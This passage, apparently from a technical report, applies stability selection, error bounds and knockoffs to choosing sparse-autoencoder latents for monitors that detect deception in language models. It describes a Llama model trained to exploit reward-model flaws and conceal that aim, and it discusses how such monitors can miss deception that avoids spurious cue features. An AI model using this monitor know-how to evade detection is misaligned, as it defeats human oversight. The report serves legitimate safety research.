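3. Repeat this many times. About 100 runs are usually enough.
4. For each variable, calculate the share of runs that picked it.
5. Keep the variables whose share is at least τ.

To try several values of λ, an analyst repeats the count for each value and keeps any variable that reaches τ for at least one of them.

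On the riboflavin data, four of the six intact genes now ranked above every shuffled gene. All six did when Meinshausen and Bühlmann also multiplied each gene's penalty by a random factor between 1 and 5 in every run, a variant they call the randomised lasso. With more variables than samples, 100 runs on half the data take only about as much computation as 25 fits on all of it, or three times as much as tenfold cross-validation.

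### The original bound

A noise variable is one with no real effect on the outcome. If V is the number of noise variables that stability selection keeps, then under two assumptions

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2τ − 1) p)

Here p is the number of candidate variables, and q is the average number the base selector picks from a half-sample, counting every λ in use. The threshold τ must be above 0.5. E(V) is the average of V over many datasets from the same source.

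The GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained had 16,384 latents. With that many candidates, a base selector that picks 50 per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 2,500 / (0.8 × 16,384), or about 0.19. An analyst who repeated the whole procedure on fresh datasets would keep, on average, at most about one noise variable for every five datasets. Other settings give these bounds:

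| Variables picked per run | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 3.05 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 12.2 | 4.88 | 3.05 |

Doubling q quadruples the bound, while raising τ from 0.6 to 0.9 only divides it by four. The analyst can set q directly by lowering λ in each run until the selector has picked q variables. With τ at 0.9, the bound is at most 1 for q up to 114.

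The bound limits the expected number of false selections, not their share of all selections, so a bound of 1 is more worrying if the analyst keeps four variables than if they keep forty. Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014) point out in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* that this is still a strict standard, because keeping the expected number below some level also keeps the probability of any false selection, and the expected share of false selections, below that level. Other methods, such as knockoffs, control the expected share directly.

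The first assumption is that the noise variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the selection probabilities, so the base selector is equally likely to pick each one. The second is that the base selector does no worse than random guessing. The proof needs both assumptions only to ensure that no noise variable has a selection probability above q/p, the average for all variables.

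The second assumption is mild but the first is not. It holds if the noise variables are independent of everything, or if every pair of them is equally correlated. As Philipp, Lee and Xing (2017), in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection*, observe, any small change to such a pattern of correlations breaks it. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that real data come with no guarantee of exchangeability, so they tested the bound on two sets of real genetic measurements. They generated the outcomes themselves in order to know which variables mattered. Across 72 settings with 20 runs each, false selections stayed close to or below the nominal limit of 2.5. (The formula gives 4 for the settings they report, so they held the method to a stricter limit than it required.)

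In a simulation from the same paper, two of 200 variables affect the outcome, and a third has no effect but is correlated with both. Once those correlations exceed 0.5, the lasso always includes the third variable. Resampling alone can't remove it, because resampling only filters out errors that vary from sample to sample, and the lasso makes this error on every half-sample. The randomised lasso picks the third variable much less often, since its random penalties sometimes put that variable at a disadvantage.

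### From noise variables to unreliable ones

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing how the half-samples are drawn and what the bound limits. Each round randomly splits the data into two non-overlapping halves and runs the base selector on both. They recommend 50 of these complementary pairs, or 100 runs. The analyst then counts votes and applies τ as before.

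They also stopped trying to define noise. Their basic quantity is the selection probability p_k, the chance that the base selector picks variable k from a fresh sample half the size of the dataset. A variable is unreliable if p_k is at most θ, a level the analyst chooses. Their theorem says that

E(unreliable variables kept) ≤ θ / (2τ − 1) × E(unreliable variables picked in one run)

The samples must be independent draws from one source, but the theorem assumes nothing about how the variables are correlated or how good the base selector is. It also holds for any number of pairs of half-samples, even one. The original proof covered an idealised procedure that uses every possible half-sample. Even 15 samples have 6,435 subsets of size seven.

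In one of their examples, the base selector picks 50 of 1,000 variables, τ is 0.6 and θ is q/p, or 0.05. The factor θ / (2τ − 1) is 0.25, so on average stability selection keeps at most a quarter as many unreliable variables as a single run on half the data does.

In practice nobody knows how many unreliable variables one run picks, so the analyst substitutes q, which is at least as large. Setting θ to q/p then gives the old formula, and the bound for 16,384 variables is again 0.19. But it now limits the expected number of kept variables that the base selector would pick from fewer than about 0.3% of fresh half-samples, rather than the number of noise variables.

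That is a very weak standard of reliability. If an analyst also wants to keep out variables with a selection probability of up to 5%, the bound rises to 3.1. At 50% it rises to 31, which is little help when the base selector picks only 50 variables per run.

Hofner and colleagues argue that the change in wording matters little. They say it is hard to think of a variable as noise if it correlates so strongly with real ones that the selector picks it more often than average. This is reasonable for a biologist who wants leads to follow up, but less so for someone who needs the variable itself to have an effect. In the simulation, for example, the lasso picked the third variable every time even though it had no effect.

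Selection probability also depends on where the data came from. Suppose one laboratory processed all the tumour samples in a study and another processed all the healthy ones. A gene whose reading reflects only the laboratory's equipment would have a selection probability near 1, and Shah and Samworth's theorem would give no reason to exclude it.

The theorem that bounds how many unreliable variables stability selection keeps requires a threshold τ above 0.5. A matching theorem bounds how many reliable variables it leaves out, but requires τ below 0.5, so no single threshold gives both guarantees. At τ = 0.9, for example, an analyst has a bound on the unreliable variables kept but not on the reliable ones left out.

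### Why the bound holds

The proof takes only a few lines. For one variable k and one split of the data, let a be 1 if the selector picks k from the first half and 0 if it does not, and define b in the same way for the second half. Neither 1 − a nor 1 − b can be negative, so

(1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ 0, which means ab ≥ a + b − 1

Averaging the inequality over all the splits gives J ≥ 2F − 1, where J is the share of splits in which both halves picked k, and F is the share of all runs that picked k. Stability selection keeps k only if F is at least τ, so J is at least 2τ − 1 for any k it keeps.

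The two halves have no samples in common, so they are independent, and the chance that both lead to the selection of k is p_k × p_k. The average of J is therefore p_k². Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with average m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. Applied to J, it gives

P(k is kept) ≤ p_k² / (2τ − 1)

Summing this bound over all the unreliable variables gives the theorem, because p_k² is at most θ × p_k for each of them, and their p_k add up to the expected number of unreliable variables that one run picks. The original bound follows in the same way. Under its assumptions, every noise variable has a p_k of at most q/p, and there are at most p noise variables, so the total is at most p × (q/p)² / (2τ − 1).

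Because the bound squares a variable's selection probability, it is much tighter for rarely selected variables than for those selected moderately often. With τ at 0.9, a variable with a selection probability of 10% has at most a 1.25% chance of being kept. The limit rises to 11% at a selection probability of 30%, and to 31% at 50%. Above about 89%, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

The proof also shows why the method uses half-size subsamples and a threshold above 0.5. Each subsample contains half the data because two larger ones would overlap and no longer be independent. This is a drawback when data are scarce, since with 50 samples the base selector runs on only 25 at a time. The threshold must exceed 0.5 because otherwise 2τ − 1 is zero or negative and Markov's inequality gives no bound.

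The argument still requires independent samples. If a study measures each patient twice and the two measurements land in different halves, the halves are no longer independent, and the chance of joint selection can exceed p_k². The analyst would have to split the data by patient. The argument does hold for any grouping of the variables chosen before seeing the data. *2D Stability Selection* (2026), which adds random noise to the data as well as subsampling it, states a version of the bound for any fixed set of variables.

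### Tighter bounds from the shape of the votes

Markov's inequality has to allow for the worst case, in which a variable's J is always either 0 or 2τ − 1. Shah and Samworth found no such case in their simulations. For unreliable variables, J was usually at or near 0, and larger values became steadily rarer. They proved two stronger bounds by ruling out distributions of J that don't occur in practice.

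The milder assumption is that the distribution of J is unimodal (has a single peak), which rules out a second cluster of probability at the threshold. The stronger assumption, r-concavity, also limits how slowly the probabilities can fall away from the peak. It is weaker than log-concavity, which the normal distribution satisfies. The r-concave bound has no simple formula, so analysts look it up in a table or use software.

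The unimodal and r-concave assumptions can tighten the bound considerably. With 16,384 variables again, about 164 picked per run (so θ is 1%), 50 pairs and τ at 0.9, the worst-case bound is 2.05, the unimodal bound is 0.71 and the r-concave bound is 0.10. Even if an analyst lowered τ to 0.57, the r-concave bound would be only 1.4.

Hofner and colleagues used all three bounds in a study of amino acid metabolism in people with autism. They had 57 candidate terms, picked 10 per run and wanted at most one false selection on average. A threshold of 0.69 met that target under r-concavity, and 0.87 met it under unimodality. Without either assumption they used a threshold of 1, which requires a term to appear in every run, but the bound was 1.75, still above the target.

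These assumptions concern the distribution of the votes, which an analyst cannot observe from one dataset, so the evidence for them comes from simulations. Shah and Samworth report one case in which the r-concave bound failed, with an average of 1.034 unreliable variables against a limit of 1. Hofner and colleagues ran simulations that included strongly correlated data, and counted noise variables instead of unreliable ones. The average count exceeded the limit in 1.2% of settings under the unimodal bound and in 4.0% under the r-concave bound. R-concavity becomes harder to satisfy as the number of pairs grows, which is one reason to stop at 50.

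### Base selectors that break the bound

Philipp and colleagues tested the original bound with base selectors that use known structure in the data. They compared three:

- the lasso, which treats every variable separately;
- the group lasso, which selects variables in groups that the analyst defines;
- the structured input-output lasso (SIOL), which predicts several outcomes at once and allows groups to overlap.

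Each method was run on thousands of datasets with the error bound set to 1. The average number of false selections was 0.20 for the lasso, 1.27 for the group lasso and 4.95 for SIOL.

Groups undermine exchangeability because a noise variable that shares a group with a real one tends to be selected along with it. This problem was worse in the SIOL tests because the groups overlapped at the edges, so when one group contained real variables, its neighbours contained a few of them too. Whole blocks of variables then entered or left the selected set together, and the number of false selections often jumped from 0 to 10 or 15 after a small change in τ.

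The results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. SIOL made fewer than 0.01 false selections on three of the synthetic designs but 12.95 on simulated human genome data. On the genome data, even the plain lasso slightly exceeded the limit, at 1.04. The bound was therefore far too high for some problems and far too low for others, and a user with real data would not know which applied.

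These results do not contradict Shah and Samworth's theorem, which bounds the expected number of selected variables with low selection probability, whether or not they are noise. A noise variable that enters with its group on most half-samples has a high selection probability, so the bound does not cover it. Most of the false selections were probably variables of this kind, which would explain the excess.

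Some recent work uses stability selection without claiming a formal guarantee. *EqOD* (2026) uses it to find which terms belong in a differential equation when the candidate terms are correlated. It treats the original error bound as motivation and relies on the observed selection frequencies, which were above 0.9 for true terms and below 0.3 for false ones. This wide gap is good evidence, but the test used equations whose true terms were already known.

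### Too few variables, and a proposed remedy

The usual complaint about stability selection with unstructured selectors is that it keeps too few variables. In *Integrated Path Stability Selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated datasets with 200 samples and 1,000 independent variables, 20 of which were truly related to the outcome. The cross-validated lasso found about 14 of those 20 but also selected more than 50 false ones. Stability selection usually made no false selections, even when the target allowed several, but it found far fewer of the 20 than the lasso did.

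They trace this to the way analysts use the bound. An analyst normally chooses a target for E(V) and a threshold, then solves the formula for q. If the true error is far below the bound, this q is much smaller than it needs to be. A small q keeps λ high, and at a high λ the weaker real variables have not yet separated from the noise. (Closely correlated variables can also split the vote so that none of them reaches τ, the problem behind *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022).)

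Losing real variables also makes predictions worse. Shah and Samworth applied stability selection to the activity of 1,908 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them from tumours. With eight genes picked per run and a limit of 0.5, they kept 1.1 genes on average under the original bound, and a classifier built on those genes misclassified 21.7% of held-out samples. Under the r-concave bound, they kept 5.1 genes at the same nominal limit, and the error fell to 15.8%.

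Melikechi and Miller's remedy, integrated path stability selection (IPSS), replaces the maximum over λ with an average. If π is the share of runs that pick a variable at a given λ, the variable's score is the average over λ of

(2π − 1)^m when π is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The method uses m = 2 (the quadratic version) or m = 3 (the cubic version). In the quadratic version, a variable selected in 90% of subsamples at every λ scores 0.64. The user chooses only a target for the number of false selections, and the method calculates the score cut-off from it.

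The higher power makes the bound much smaller. Suppose, for simplicity, that the base selector picks 50 of 16,384 variables at every λ, and that the cut-off is just low enough to admit a variable selected in 90% of subsamples at every λ. With 50 pairs of subsamples, the bound falls from 0.19 to about 0.005 in the quadratic version and 0.0001 in the cubic one. The user can therefore lower the cut-off and keep more variables while meeting the same target.

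Melikechi and Miller compared five versions of stability selection on data from 351 prostate cancer patients, with a target of one false selection, and on the colon data, with a target of 0.5. They set τ at 0.75 for the three older versions.

| Method | Proteins kept, prostate (of 125) | Genes kept, colon (of 1,908) |
|---|---|---|
| Original bound | 4 | 1 |
| Unimodal bound | 4 | 2 |
| R-concave bound | 5 | 7 |
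| IPSS, quadratic | 8 | 11 |
| IPSS, cubic | 10 | 16 |

A literature search linked every protein and gene in the longer lists to the disease. This is weak confirmation, because nobody has a complete list of the proteins and genes involved. The simulations are better evidence. In nearly all of them, IPSS found more real variables than the older versions, and its number of false selections was closer to the target.

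This bound requires a new assumption. For the quadratic version, the chance that a noise variable is selected in both halves of two different splits must be no more than (q/p)⁴. That would follow if the splits were independent and the variable had a selection probability of at most q/p. But every split reuses the same data, so a variable that looks useful by luck in one split will often look useful in the next. The assumption can therefore fail for a noise variable whose selection probability is exactly q/p, the average. It is easier to meet when that probability is well below average, as it is for many noise variables because the real variables account for part of q.

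Melikechi and Miller acknowledge that the condition is unlikely to hold in general, especially when real and noise variables are highly correlated. However, in a simulation where neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.9, only a small proportion of the noise variables violated it over the range of λ the method uses. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) relaxes the condition somewhat, requiring it to hold only after integrating over λ rather than at each value. Even so, the IPSS bound depends on an assumption about noise variables that users cannot check on their own data, whereas Shah and Samworth's worst-case bound needs only independent samples.

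## Does the guarantee still hold when the dictionary itself is retrained?

Shah and Samworth's theorem makes no assumption about the base selector, but it needs a fixed list of variables. In a genetic study, gene 812 is the same gene in every half-sample, but latent 812 can represent different features in different dictionaries, so a developer has to decide which latents correspond before adding up votes across dictionaries. No published study seems to have used stability selection on retrained SAEs for monitoring, so we have to work out from the theorems whether the guarantee carries over.

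The closest related method is a filter for latents in Boltz-1, a model of protein structure. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how well latents recur across seeds to help choose which ones a language model should evaluate. Of 141 latents, 17 reached the stability cut-off of 0.5, and nine of those were interpretable. Eight other interpretable latents fell below it.

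### A common list for every run

The developer can fix the list in advance by training one dictionary, the reference dictionary, on text that no other run will use. Its latents (say 16,384 of them) take the place of the genes. Each later run then has four steps:

1. Train a new dictionary from new starting weights.
2. Encode the labelled conversations with it and let the base selector pick, say, 40 of its latents.
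3. Match the new latents one-to-one with the reference latents, and accept a pair if its cosine is at least c.
4. Give a vote to every reference latent whose match is among the 40.

Suppose reference latent 7,310 fires on covering something up, and its match in a new dictionary is latent 2,204, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. If the base selector picks latent 2,204, then latent 7,310 gets a vote. It gets no vote if the selector does not pick latent 2,204, or if the match has a cosine similarity of only 0.6.

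A vote requires more than a match because two latents can point in similar directions and still fire on different text, as Nelson and colleagues found. If the base selector also picks the matching latent, that latent at least helps to separate the labelled conversations. Meeting both conditions doesn't show that the two latents have the same effect inside the language model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) treats that as a separate check and suggests reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output, alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. This check matters less for a monitor, which only reads activations, than for editing the model's behaviour.

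The reference dictionary needs to be trained with its own seed and on its own text. If the developer used one of the ten runs as the reference, that run would match itself perfectly, and a rule of ten votes out of ten would really be nine out of nine. If the reference and the later runs shared text, quirks in that text could produce the same latents in all of them and make them agree more than runs on fresh text would.

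For the theorem, the four steps together count as one base selector, which takes text and labels and returns a subset of the reference latents. Because training starts from random weights, the same data can produce different subsets, but this does not invalidate the guarantee. *Cluster Stability Selection* allows the base selector to be random or deterministic given the data, and defines the selection probability over the randomness in both the data and the selector.

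When the dictionary is retrained, a reference latent's selection probability is the chance that a new run produces a match for it and selects that match. This can't exceed the latent's reappearance probability, which requires only the match. What we can conclude about retraining from either probability depends on what the developer changes between runs.

### Resampling the labels

In the simplest design, the developer uses only the reference dictionary and resamples the labelled conversations. This is ordinary stability selection with latents in place of genes, so the theorem applies unchanged.

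*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which looks for units that steer a language model towards a particular language, uses a similar check. It repeats the selection on bootstrap samples (random samples of its data, drawn with replacement) and reports how much the selected sets overlap. It also replaces any unit whose effect has the same sign in too few of the samples, for example fewer than 90%. A LessWrong post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, applies resampling to lasso regressions that link latents to one another.

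The labelled examples must be independent, which is easy to get wrong with data on deception. One of the datasets described earlier pairs each of 306 facts with an honest and a deceptive prompt. Both versions of a fact should go in the same half, or the two halves will share material. Zhang and colleagues' extra dialogues come from 12 templates, so a strict split would put six templates in each half, however many dialogues there are. Deceptive examples are rare in some datasets. Shah and Samworth handled a similar imbalance by giving each subsample the same class proportions as the full data. The theorem still holds, but its averages then refer to datasets with those proportions.

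The guarantee does not cover retraining, because this design keeps the dictionary fixed. A latent that appears in only one of twenty retrained dictionaries can still win every vote.

### New seeds on the same text

The next design keeps the text and the labels and changes the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues used it to measure reappearance, with an anchor dictionary in the role of the reference. Once the text, the labels and the reference are fixed, nothing links one run to another. If a latent has probability π of getting a vote in one run, its number of votes in R runs follows a binomial distribution:

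P(at least m votes) = Σ C(R, j) π^j (1 − π)^(R − j), summed over j from m to R

This is an exact probability, so there is no need for Markov's inequality or for half-samples.

Under a rule that requires only a match in at least nine of ten runs, a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.5 has an 11 in 1,024 chance of passing. If all 16,384 latents had that probability, about 176 would pass. This is the worst case when no latent's probability is above 0.5, because latents with lower probabilities pass less often. Real dictionaries should do better. In the main type of dictionary that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, 38% of latents were neither stable nor unstable. If all of those had a probability of 0.5, about 67 would pass.

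The developer can reduce the number by training more dictionaries, or by choosing a short list of candidates before looking at any votes. The table compares four rules. Stricter rules are more likely to discard stable latents, so the last column shows the chance that each rule keeps a latent that reappears 95% of the time.

| Matches required | Expected to pass, of 16,384 latents at 0.5 | Expected to pass, of 50 candidates at 0.5 | Chance that a latent at 0.95 passes |
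|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 176 | 0.54 | 91% |
| 10 of 10 | 16 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 18 of 20 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 36% |

Requiring a match in every run is a poor way to use the dictionaries. Requiring a match in eighteen of twenty runs lets through fewer unreliable latents than requiring ten of ten, and it keeps 92% of the good ones instead of 60%. But no rule sharply separates latents with a reappearance probability above 0.5 from those below it. If all 50 candidates had a probability of 0.8, about ten would pass the eighteen-of-twenty rule, and a developer who considers 0.8 too low would count those as mistakes.

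With 50 candidates, there is at most a 5% chance that any candidate with a probability of 0.5 or less passes the ten-of-ten rule. Under the twenty-of-twenty rule, the same limit applies to candidates with a probability of up to about 0.71.

A rule that also requires the base selector to pick the match is much stricter. If at most 40 reference latents receive votes in each run, the selection probabilities of all the latents add up to at most 40. At most 80 latents can therefore have a selection probability of 0.5, and if passing requires votes in nine of ten runs, an average of 0.86 latents out of those 80 would pass. Spreading the 40 votes over more latents would lower this average, because each latent would pass much less often. Ten runs are therefore enough to bring the expected number of unreliable latents that pass below one, even without a list of candidates.

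Every probability in this design is conditional on one body of text, which is the design's weakness. The reappearance rates described earlier also depend on a fixed data order. Lim and colleagues call the fixed order a main limitation, because their experiments do not show whether stable latents would still reappear if the data were reordered.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) gives some evidence that latents often don't recur when a dictionary is retrained. Li trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M. Two runs used the same starting weights and the same text, but he shuffled the activations differently within chunks of a million. At a strict cosine cut-off of 0.9, the two runs overlapped by only 30%. Runs that also had different starting weights overlapped by 20%. The 30% figure comes from one pair of runs on a small model, and more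 latents would match at a cut-off of 0.7. Still, it suggests that experiments with a fixed data order leave out a large source of variation. The developer can include this variation without extra training runs by reshuffling the data for every seed. The votes remain binomial, but they still don't measure the effect of training on different text.

### Training on half-samples

The developer can use Shah and Samworth's complementary pairs to test whether latents recur when the text changes. This means randomly splitting both the unlabelled documents and the labelled conversations in half, training a dictionary on each half, and counting votes as before. Five such splits give ten dictionaries.

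The theorem applies to this design because the two halves of a split are independent, as the proof requires. They share no documents, conversations or starting weights. The proof would fail if both halves started from the same weights.

However, the bound is easy to misread. With 40 latents chosen per run, a threshold τ of 0.9 and the usual choice of θ (the average selection probability, 40/16,384), it is

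(40/16,384) / 0.8 × 40 ≈ 0.12

That looks excellent, since it promises about one unreliable latent in every eight repetitions of the whole procedure. But a θ of 40/16,384 is about 0.24%. The bound therefore counts a latent as unreliable only if fewer than one retraining in 400 would choose it again. A developer who maintains a monitor would also want to exclude latents that fail to return in half of all retrainings. For θ = 0.5, the bound is

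0.5 / 0.8 × 40 = 25

There are 40 votes per run, and a latent needs votes from at least 90% of the runs to be kept, so the procedure can keep at most 44 latents on average. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that more than half of the monitor's latents are unreliable in the relevant sense. Lowering the bound to one at θ = 0.5 would require the base selector to pick fewer than two latents per run.

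The number 25 corresponds to a worst case in which 80 latents share the 40 votes, each with a selection probability of 0.5. The theorem limits each latent's chance of being kept to 31%, and 31% of 80 is about 25. Under a binomial count with the same ten dictionaries, 0.86 of the 80 would be kept on average.

The gap arises because the half-samples overlap. Two halves from different splits share about half their documents. If the corpus is unusually rich in court filings, most of the half-samples are too, and a latent for court filings may get nearly every vote even though a fresh corpus would often fail to produce it. Splitting the same corpus more times doesn't fix this. The true number of unreliable latents is probably well below 25, since each run also starts from independently drawn weights, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

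Shah and Samworth's sharper bounds help less here than they do in genetics. If the votes have a single-peaked distribution, the bound for five splits falls from 25 to about 13. But the simulations supporting that assumption covered variables with selection probabilities near the average (0.24% in this example), so they give little reason to trust the assumption for latents selected in half of runs.

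### Disjoint blocks of text

The developer can make the vote counts binomial again by training each dictionary on separate documents. To do this, the developer divides the unlabelled text into one block per run and trains one dictionary on each block, with its own seed. All the runs use the same labelled conversations. Given those conversations and the reference dictionary, the runs are independent and equally likely to vote for a given latent. The calculations for new seeds therefore apply unchanged, including the limit of 0.86 for nine votes out of ten, but the probability now covers fresh text from the same source as well as a fresh seed.

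Beinrucker, Dogan and Blanchard worked out the general theory in *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014). They divide a dataset into L disjoint parts, run the base selector on each, and can repeat the division any number of times. With L = 2, their result reproduces Shah and Samworth's. As L grows, the bound on unreliable selections falls exponentially. For ten parts, a threshold of 0.9 and θ = 0.5, their formula gives a bound of 826 unreliable selections out of 16,384 latents, compared with 176 from the exact binomial calculation. Their figure is higher because it also covers repeated divisions, whose parts overlap. A developer who divides the text only once can use the binomial figure.

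They also warn against making L as large as possible. A larger L means smaller parts, which give the base selector less information. The selection probabilities then move closer to those of random guessing, so the useful variables become harder to tell from the rest. In their simulations, the choice of L made only a small difference.

For SAEs, the size of the parts matters a great deal. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on smaller sets with their 500-million-token run. The share of a ReLU dictionary's latents that passed the strict matching rule rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. The smaller sets came from the same stream of text as the large one, so dictionaries trained on blocks of different documents might match less well. Lim and colleagues found a similar effect in runs with different seeds. Excluding latents that matched in only one of the two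 other runs, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

A company that split its usual training text into ten blocks would therefore lose many latents that full-size runs would have found again. It can avoid this by making each block as large as a normal training set, because unlabelled text is plentiful and the language model can produce activations for any document. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, trained each dictionary on a billion tokens from a public sample of ten billion, which would have supplied ten disjoint blocks of that size. Dictionary training is limited by compute rather than data, so it doesn't need the half-samples that suit fields where data are scarce.

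Zhang and colleagues obtained 424 deceptive runs. Splitting them into ten disjoint blocks would leave about 42 in each, too few for choosing among thousands of latents. Using the same labels for every retraining run avoids this problem but makes the result conditional on those labels. A latent that separates these particular conversations by chance can win a vote in every retraining run, so a perfect record would show that the latent persists without showing that it is relevant to deception.

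### Limits of the guarantee

The blocks must consist of whole documents. Tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and a style, so if half of a contract goes into one block and half into another, the two dictionaries learn from nearly the same material. Web text also contains many copies of the same page, so the developer should remove duplicates before dividing the text. Otherwise, copies of a page can end up in different blocks, and the blocks will not be independent.

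The probability also depends on the size of the training set. Shah and Samworth note that the share of votes is an unbiased estimate of the selection probability at the size of the subsample, but generally not at the size of the full dataset. If the developer trains the runs on 100 million tokens and the deployed dictionary on a billion, the guarantee covers only dictionaries trained on 100 million. Evidence that agreement rises with more data suggests that most latents found reliably in small runs would also appear in a larger one, but no theorem guarantees this.

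The guarantee also depends on the cut-off c, which determines what counts as the same latent. At c = 0.7, a match can lie up to 46 degrees from the reference direction. Two runs could each have a match for the same reference latent, with the matches on opposite sides of it and at right angles to each other. At c = 0.9, the two matches could be at most 52 degrees apart. The activation correlations that Lim and colleagues measured suggest that extreme cases are rare, but a developer can check directly by comparing the matches.

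The choice of c can also greatly change the number of matches. In dictionaries with 256 active latents per token, Lim and colleagues replaced the cut-off of 0.7 with one calibrated on random pairs of latents, and the matched share rose from at most 4.4% to at least 12.6%. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off left fewer stable latents in every SAE type they tested. The developer has to choose c before counting votes, because trying several values and keeping the one with the most favorable result would invalidate the calculation.

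Changing the training recipe also changes the probabilities. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of dictionaries trained from different seeds. In dictionaries with 512 latents, 91.8% of the latents had a match in the other dictionary. The share was 87.0% with 4,096 latents and 54.5% with 32,768, though the largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many active latents. A team that plans to enlarge its dictionary therefore can't rely on votes from dictionaries of the current size.

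Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover an updated language model or a new kind of text. The binomial calculation treats each run as a random draw from one population of possible runs, and a developer can't sample today from a population that includes future models or next year's traffic. The developer could train dictionaries on several earlier versions of the model and see which latents persist. That would be useful evidence about past updates, but it wouldn't bound what the next update will change.

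### The full procedure

The procedure uses both resampled labels and disjoint blocks because they address different kinds of instability. It first resamples labels on the reference dictionary to produce a short list of candidates, then uses the blocks to test whether those candidates survive retraining. Using the same labels for both stages doesn't invalidate the binomial count, because the count is already conditional on those labels.

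1. Fix the language model, the layer, the SAE type, the dictionary size, the number of training tokens and the source of text. Fix the matching rule and c as well.
2. Decide how often a latent must return to count as reliable (θ), how many dictionaries to train and how many votes to require. With θ = 0.5, 18 votes out of 20 is a reasonable choice.
3. Remove duplicate documents and divide the rest into 21 blocks, each large enough for a normal training run.
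4. Train the reference dictionary on one block.
5. Run ordinary stability selection on the reference dictionary with resampled labels. Keep related conversations in the same half and preserve the proportion of deceptive or harmful examples. Take the 50 latents with the most votes as candidates, and make no changes to the list afterwards.
6. Train one dictionary on each of the other 20 blocks, with new starting weights and a new data order every time.
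7. Encode the full labelled set with each new dictionary and let the base selector pick 40 latents.
8. Match each dictionary with the reference. A candidate gets a vote if its match has a cosine of at least c and is among the 40.
9. Keep the candidates with at least 18 votes.
10. Record the guarantee together with its conditions. Here, the expected number of kept latents with a selection probability of 0.5 or less is at most 0.01, for dictionaries trained by this recipe on text from this source and judged with these labels.
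11. When a new dictionary goes into service, match the kept latents to it and check that old and new latents fire on the same conversations. Then refit the monitor's weights and threshold, and list any latent that no longer has a match.

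## How can features linked to deception or misuse only by chance be kept out?

A latent can appear in every retrained dictionary and still have nothing to do with deception. Suppose every deceptive example in a training set has a system prompt that mentions a secret. A latent for the word "secret" might appear in all twenty dictionaries, and the base selector would pick it each time because it separates the deceptive examples from the others. A monitor built on this latent would miss deception that doesn't mention a secret, such as the false payroll report, and would flag harmless mentions of one, such as by people planning a surprise party.

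Persistence and relevance need separate checks. An irrelevant latent may separate the labelled examples by luck, and statistical tests can limit how often that happens. It may also separate them because of how the dataset was built, in which case no test on that dataset will reveal the problem.

### Testing thousands of latents at once

If a developer tests 65,536 irrelevant latents and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05, about 3,277 will pass by chance. One common way to set a stricter standard is to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of keeping even one irrelevant latent. Bonferroni correction does this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so each latent needs a p-value below 0.00000076.

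The other approach limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of irrelevant latents among those kept. As Barber and Candès (2015) explain in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, someone who makes 100 discoveries with the FDR limited to 10% can expect at most about 10 to be false. That may be acceptable for a monitor that adds up hundreds of latents, but it is risky for a decision tree that uses three.

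An independent researcher tested latents for links to concealment, using Bonferroni correction to account for the number of tests. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model (the model that scores replies during training) and to hide this aim. The data were 3,573 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one concealed the aim and the other confessed it. The researcher ran each stored response through the model, averaged the activations over its tokens, encoded the average with a public SAE and ran a t-test on every latent.

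Forty-three latents passed. The researcher reports that the signal also appeared in separate releases of the dataset, but disappeared in a related dataset about exploiting the reward model without concealment. It also disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation, probably because the two conversations in a pair share a prompt, which dilutes the difference.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for most of the 43, although one of the five printed as examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is too high to pass. It is less clear that they detect concealment. Latent 6725 fires on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and latent 53054 on replies that praise the question and then change the subject. The researcher repeated the analysis on the original Llama model, which had no training in concealment:

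| Latent | Difference in the deceptive model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (did not pass Bonferroni) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Half of the difference for latent 53054 already existed in the original model, so at least that part comes from the wording of the responses. Latent 33404 is more promising because it responds only after the deceptive training. But both models were processing stored text rather than writing it, so even this latent may respond to phrases that the training made familiar.

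### Knockoffs

A t-test looks at one latent at a time, so a latent that merely correlates with a relevant one can pass too. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, developed a method called Model-X knockoffs that asks whether a latent still helps to predict the label when all the other latents are known. If it doesn't, they call it null. The method has four steps:

1. Make a synthetic copy of every latent without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the values unchanged.
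2. Fit one classifier, such as an L1-penalised logistic regression, to the latents and their copies together.
3. For each latent, calculate W = |b| − |b̃|, where b is the weight of the latent and b̃ is the weight of its copy.
4. Find the smallest positive t for which the ratio below is at most q, the target FDR. Keep every latent with a W of at least t.

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t)

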